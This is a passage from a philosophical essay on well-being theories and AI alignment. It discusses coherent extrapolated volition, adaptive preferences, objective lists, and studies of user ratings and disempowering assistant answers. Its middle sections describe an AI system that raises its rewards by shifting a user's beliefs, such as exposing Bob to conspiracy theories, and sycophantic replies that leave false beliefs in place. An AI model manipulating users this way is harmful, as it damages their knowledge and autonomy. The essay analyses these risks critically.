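Hume's view of reason implies that even perfect information may leave harmful goals in place. Heathwood (2006) makes the same point against Brandt, arguing that base or irrational desires can survive such information. Railton accepts that some people, given their makeup, may need unappealing things to flourish. He would say that a cruel desire is morally bad, without denying that satisfying it could benefit the person who has it. On self-harm, he expects an adviser's wishes to match the person's physical and mental health fairly well, since these matter to most people even on reflection. That is a prediction about people in general, so a theorist who wants a guarantee for each person will have to say that some things are bad for us whatever we would want.

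### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should aim to satisfy idealised desires. His "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. The AI would act on these wishes only where they converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that, after extrapolation, nearly all humans might want not to be turned into paperclips but might still disagree about pizza toppings.

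In comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky describes how this might work for one person. The AI builds a model that predicts the person's decisions. If the person mistakes a glass of bleach for water, an accurate model predicts that they will drink it. The AI then replaces the person's beliefs in the model with its own more accurate ones but keeps their values. When the AI runs the model again, it predicts that the person would choose water.

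The method depends on separating values from beliefs, which is easy in the bleach case but much harder in the sisters' case. "I want nothing more to do with her" might express what the woman values, or it might follow from a false belief that her sister meant to humiliate her. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy and that getting coherent advice out of it is not trivial.

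Muehlhauser and Williamson connect CEV with the philosophers' ideal adviser and ask whether Sobel's objections to the adviser also apply to CEV. They think a definition of well-being has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas CEV can tolerate some error because it is a way of finding out what is good for people. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated along different paths, and having them vote and trade in a kind of parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The parliament would combine conflicting advisers without requiring any of them to live several lives and forget them. But no member could compare all the possible lives, and someone would still have to decide which versions get a seat.

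Those who defend CEV as a method for finding out what is good for a person still need an account of what is good for that person, because a method can be more or less accurate only if there is something for it to be accurate about.

### Reliance that a person would endorse

The January 2026 constitution by Askell and colleagues applies a modest version of the idea to users who rely on Claude. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so relying on Claude is fine unless they have said they want to improve their own skills. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about their having other good sources of support.

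This is a much weaker requirement than Railton's. People can reflect carefully and still rely on false beliefs, and the woman might endorse her nightly conversations with Claude because she wrongly thinks nobody else would listen. The constitution also has a broader condition that Claude should not encourage reliance when it can reasonably infer that the reliance isn't in the person's interest.

Claude is supposed to serve users' long-term well-being without imposing its own idea of what is good for them, by drawing on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life. By that standard, it should be honest and encourage genuine connection, and avoid flattery, fostering isolation, paternalism and moralising. These judgments don't obviously depend on what a particular user would want if informed, and some look more like entries on an objective list. Claude is also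 supposed to avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, which limits how far it can act on a guess about their informed desires.

### What users rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might have moved users away from their own values or from the truth. They used other Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They checked for three risks: that the user would come to hold distorted beliefs, hand moral judgments over to the AI, or let it make decisions that depend on the user's values. The most common severe risk was that of distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

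The researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a larger share of thumbs up than the average for all rated conversations.

Ratings followed a different pattern when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Some people had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, sometimes because it didn't sound like them. Ratings were well below average where actions or value judgments had been distorted, but above average where users had adopted a false belief, presumably because most of them still held it.

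The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers often identified distorted actions and judgments by the user's expressions of regret. People who say they regret following advice are likely to rate it badly. The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying for developers. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations (about 720) showed signs of an adopted false belief, and 0.018% (about 270) showed signs of a distorted action. Both figures are probably too low, because many people never return to tell the AI how things turned out.

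Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would discourage disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and had the reward model choose the best. If the reward model penalised disempowering answers, their share should have fallen as it chose from more answers, but the share barely changed. The reward model didn't favour these answers as clearly as users' ratings did, but it didn't reliably steer away from them either.

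The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes gave different verdicts on nearly identical answers. For example, it could pass an answer for adding "but you know best" to the same advice. The study of ratings includes only people who chose to give feedback, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Its results show that a thumbs up is poor evidence that a user has avoided the risk, but because of these limits they don't show that users liked the conversations because of it.

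### Asking again later

Sharma and colleagues suggest training on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction, and having assistants periodically check in with users. Suppose a developer asked the woman to rate answer A again after six months. By then she would know whether her sister had called, and she would have repeatedly felt what the silence was like. Her experience would partly replace Brandt's vivid representation, without anyone having to choose how to present the facts.

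Her later rating would be closer to an informed desire only to the extent that she had learned the relevant facts. If she never learned why her sister was angry, she would still misunderstand the quarrel six months later. The users who adopted false beliefs and still gave a thumbs up show that ratings can stay high when people don't discover their mistakes. Hindsight should work better for code, because a user who runs a program the next day will usually find out whether it works.

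She would also have lived with only one of the two answers, so even if she reread answer B, she couldn't know whether it would have led to a reconciliation. A developer could randomly give similar users one kind of answer or the other and compare their ratings months later. This would show which kind people are more often glad to have received, but not which would have been better for her.

The answer may also have changed the person who judges it. Railton notes that giving people information, or even asking them to reflect on their preferences, can alter the interests one is trying to measure. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies made people more certain that they had been right. If answer A did this to the woman, she might look back on it gratefully because it had persuaded her. She might also rate answer A higher in six months because she has stopped hoping to hear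 from her sister and now expects less.

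## Adaptive preferences and objective lists

If the woman stops hoping to hear from her sister and comes to prefer life without her, she may have an adaptive preference, meaning one formed by adjusting to limited options. She may hold it sincerely, and an assistant can easily satisfy it. But the preference may reflect what she could get more than what is good for her, and her ratings will not show whether it does.

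### Sour grapes

In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster took his main example from Aesop. A fox cannot reach some grapes, decides they are sour, and concludes he doesn't want them. If getting what we want is all that matters, the fox loses nothing by going without. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest can't justify leaving him without any.

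Elster distinguished adaptive preference formation from character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their wants. A Stoic who trains himself to want less knows what he is doing and why, whereas the fox's preference changes without his awareness because wanting something out of reach is unpleasant. The woman could decide, after talking it over with a friend, to stop waiting for a call, or her hope could fade over two years of silence as she came to remember her sister's company as worse than it was. She might rate answer A equally high in both cases.

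A preference can also change because someone has learned something, and Elster suggested a way to tell this apart from adaptation. Suppose a man prefers the country while he lives there, prefers the city after moving, and would switch again if he went back. He has probably got used to each place. If he had learned that city life suited him better, he should still prefer the city after moving back.

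### The widows near Calcutta

The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against measuring well-being by happiness or satisfied desires. People who have long been poor or dominated cannot grieve about it all their lives, so they learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. As a result, they may report contentment while hungry or ill.

Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows. For "indifferent" health alone, which is more a matter of judgment, the figures were 45.6% and zero. Widows were an especially deprived group in India, so Sen thought they had come to accept their condition, not that they were healthier.

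The survey recorded what people said about their health, not what they wanted. Some widows may have felt ill but thought it improper to complain to an interviewer, in which case their desires had not shrunk. Still, an official who sent doctors where people complained most would have sent them to the widowers.

Sen proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, their real opportunities to do or be things they have reason to value. He was reluctant to fix a list of capabilities, but the philosopher Martha Nussbaum did. Her list in *Women and Human Development* (2000) has ten entries, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. Nussbaum describes badly malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and showed no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. They then began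 to demand better services. If officials had considered only the women's earlier preferences, they would have seen little need to improve their conditions.

Nussbaum's list sets out what governments should guarantee, so it is not a full theory of individual well-being. The guarantees cover opportunities, which people are free not to use, so someone with enough food may still choose to fast.

### Who counts as adapted

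People can easily call a preference adaptive just because they disapprove of it. Many disabled people are happy with their lives, and some would not want a cure, but others often dismiss what they say as adaptation. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this dismissal assumes disability makes people worse off, when disabled people's testimony is part of the evidence on that question. People in a hostile society could use the same reasoning to dismiss a gay man's contentment with being gay.

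In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader raises a related worry about aid to poor women. A woman who eats last in her household may know that she is undernourished, but also that she could lose her home if she protested. She has made the best of bad options and may want more food as much as anyone. Khader reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, were formed in bad conditions, and would probably change if the person reflected on them and her conditions improved. Khader sees the suspicion of such a preference as a reason to talk with the woman about it rather than override her.

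Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that adaptation does not explain what is wrong with a preference. A dancer who can no longer perform after an injury might come to love teaching. Her preference adapted to the options she had left, yet nothing seems wrong with it. If satisfying the malnourished women's modest preferences did them little good, there must be another explanation, such as that hunger was bad for them. Dorsey's argument is convincing as a claim about what well-being is, but adaptation still matters when preferences are used as evidence. If someone wants a thing because nothing else was available, her preference is weak evidence of how she would compare it with the alternatives.

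An informed-desire theorist would hope that full information corrects harmful adaptive preferences. It would correct the fox's, since he would want the grapes again if he learned they were ripe. But some bad desires would survive, and Lauinger (2013), in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, suggests that these may rest on values learned in childhood, not on mistakes about ordinary facts. A woman who grew up believing that wives deserve less than their husbands could learn all about nutrition and still think it right to eat last.

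The informed-desire theorist could reply that full information includes knowing vividly what it is like to live as an equal. That knowledge would probably undo more adaptive preferences, but it revives Rosati's worry that full information could change a person too much. Lauinger imagines an open, trusting man whose informed self learns that his wife is having an affair with his best friend. The informed self may become guarded and want things that do not suit the trusting man.

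### Goods that do not depend on wanting them

If the widows were ill, any objective list theory that includes health implies that their illness was bad for them, whatever they wanted or said in the survey. We can therefore use such a theory to criticise an adapted preference without predicting what anyone would want under better conditions.

Critics ask why some things are on the list and others are not. Some list theorists reply that explanation has to stop somewhere. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, tries to explain what the goods have in common. He argues that they are desirable, by which he means that they meet five conditions:

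1. Most people want the good most of the time.
2. Most people who get it welcome it, even if they did not want it before.
3. The satisfaction it brings lasts.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

These attitudes are evidence that something is good, but on Reichlin's view they don't make it good. People seldom rejoice in being healthy, for example, but they see the value of health when they fall ill. Reichlin's list of goods consists of friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. He doubts that pleasure as such belongs on it, because pleasure often fails to satisfy for long. Theorists disagree about whether to include religion, play and virtue, but nearly all their lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement.

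Reichlin's test deals fairly well with adaptation because it considers how people feel once they have the good. It works less well where a whole society has adapted, since most people there may not want the good, and those who have never had it cannot miss it. It also leaves some of the arbitrariness. Reichlin allows stamp collecting as an achievement but rules out counting blades of grass because he requires a goal to have a recognisable place in human life, which is not one of his five conditions.

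A second objection is that a list can alienate people from their own good. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Railton argues that what is good for a person must be able to engage that person, at least if they were rational and aware. If the woman reconciles with her sister and feels nothing, then or later, it seems odd to insist that the relationship benefits her. Reichlin replies that most people come to value the goods on his list once they experience them. He accepts that a few may not, and the objection still applies to them.

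List theorists can point out that people often say "it's good for you whether you like it or not". Lauinger answers that people usually say this about means to an end, such as medicine. The patient may hate the medicine, but she wants the health it brings.

Hybrid theories hold that something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and she wants or enjoys it. Parfit suggested a view of this kind in 1984. On Lauinger's version, health is part of someone's well-being if and only if she desires it. She need not desire each particular instance of a good, so if she wants aesthetic experience, a song she has never heard of can benefit her.

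A hybrid theory rules out cruel desires because other people's suffering is not on the list, and it avoids alienation because the person has to care about the goods that benefit them. But it brings back the problem of adaptation. If a widow had truly lost all desire for health, being healthy would add nothing to her well-being.

Lauinger defends the hybrid view against this objection, and he allows only counterexamples that we have good evidence could happen. This restriction helps him with the case of the widows, because the survey shows only that few of them complained. They may still have wanted to be well, since people can give up expecting something and still want it. A hybrid theorist can therefore say that better health would have benefited them, but would need evidence that distinguishes wanting from expecting, which a rating does not provide.

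### When the system changes what people want

An assistant trained on the choices of people who expect little can learn to offer less. Suppose a woman who has felt exhausted for years asks for advice and is shown two answers, one suggesting that she go to bed earlier and the other explaining how to get a free blood test. If she thinks doctors are for other people, she may prefer the first, and training on her choice will make similar answers more common for everyone.

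Adaptive preferences probably distort thumbs-up ratings more than comparisons, because someone with low expectations may approve of almost any polite answer. If she compares two answers, she can notice that one offers more. But a model that has already learned to offer little may rarely produce the better answer. This is a prediction from how the training works, and testing it would require information about the raters' circumstances.

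A system can also raise its ratings by changing what people want. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking model left people more inclined to seek AI companionship. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard training assumes that a person has one fixed reward function, which assigns a number to whatever the AI does. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's current state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state.

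One of their examples concerns Bob, whom an AI system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. At first he values being left alone at +10 per turn and being exposed at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values further exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100. Over three turns, the totals depend on which version of Bob does the judging:

| Whose values count | Leave Bob alone each turn | Expose Bob each turn |
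|---|---|---|
| Bob at each turn | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

If the system maximises the rewards Bob gives at each turn, it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. With only two turns, it would leave him alone, because that earns a total reward of 20 and influencing him earns zero. Judging the outcome by Bob's preferences at the end gives the system an even stronger incentive to influence him. Carroll and colleagues compare this with ordinary RLHF, in which raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

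Judging by Bob's initial values protects him here, but it can also keep people tied to the values they started with. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial values may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would later have questioned.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight alignment criteria, including these three, and find that each either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the AI. If poverty has shrunk the person's desires, this criterion preserves that effect. Another treats one set of preferences as correct, as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition does, so somebody has to choose the set. The most cautious criterion allows a course of action only if every version of the person that could arise would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only option it allows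 is doing nothing.

The same numbers also fit a case that seems different. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge now but will be glad of it once she has more energy. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the numbers can permit influencing Diana but forbid influencing Bob. An objective list can distinguish them, because exercise improves Diana's health while conspiracy theories damage Bob's knowledge. But it doesn't settle whether the trainer should nudge someone who wants to be left alone, a question Carroll and colleagues leave open.

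The numbers are invented, and adding them up assumes that scores from different versions of a person are comparable, which philosophers dispute. The examples show that each criterion can fail, but they don't measure how often real systems influence people in this way.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest governing how AI systems change people's preferences over time. They want changes that people can endorse on reflection and that have a sound basis in knowledge. Bob might well endorse his new outlook, so whether the change in him is acceptable depends mainly on the knowledge requirement. That requirement introduces something very like an item on an objective list.

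### Who writes the list

Several proposals from 2026 would train AI systems for well-being more directly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. A user could ask the assistant to act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. If the assistant disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why, using her stated goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it. Developers would train and test the assistant partly on later outcomes, such as whether users regretted their decisions or made progress towards their goals.

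This is a good answer to much of the charge of paternalism, because the user chooses the role, states her aims and can leave. Anderson and colleagues admit that it is incomplete, since defaults and labels also steer people, and they want both to be audited. The company still writes part of the list when it decides which outcomes to measure.

Their proposal is less well protected against adaptation. A user who expects little may state modest goals and never ask for a coach. One measure they suggest is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a standard questionnaire on which people who have adapted to deprivation could score well, for the reasons Sen gave. These people may also feel little regret about opportunities they never thought they had.

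*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compares the immediate benefits of AI with its possible long-term harms for four aspects of well-being: cognitive capacity, social health, emotional well-being, and identity and agency. It cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive with AI at first but gradually lost expertise. A test of skill could detect that loss even if the specialists were satisfied, so such tests are less exposed to adaptation than questionnaires about contentment.

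Someone must still decide which skills are worth keeping, and a specialist might be glad to lose a tedious one. Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare they are promoting, over what period and according to which values. They do not want to replace people's immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of welfare. Stating these choices would help users see and challenge a paternalistic one, but it would not tell developers when to go against a user's wishes.

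Laukkonen and colleagues draw on hedonism, desire theories, objective lists and perfectionism, which holds that people flourish by developing virtues and exercising their human capacities well. They expect these theories to support one another, since virtues can help people achieve their goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. That is often true, but the theories have conflicting implications for someone who is content with very little, and combining them does not show which to follow.

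They would let many communities and institutions shape the values of AI systems, rather than one company or government. By contrast, Chinese law requires generative AI to conform to "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. Their example of public involvement is a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 people to draft principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and performed equally well on benchmarks.

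Public drafting gives people a say in the list, and letting each user choose an assistant reduces the risk that the majority will impose its values. But a community can share adaptive preferences. If most people near Calcutta in 1944 thought that widows should not complain, a list they wrote together might have given little weight to widows' health.

Nussbaum's emphasis on opportunities suggests a less paternalistic way to use a list. Developers could use it to decide what an assistant should mention and what they should measure, while leaving the choice to the user. The assistant could tell the exhausted woman about the blood test, help her book it if she wanted, and accept a refusal. Her refusal might still reflect an adaptive preference. Khader would encourage further discussion, but she thinks people are more likely to revise such preferences when their conditions improve, and an assistant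 can do little to change most of those conditions.
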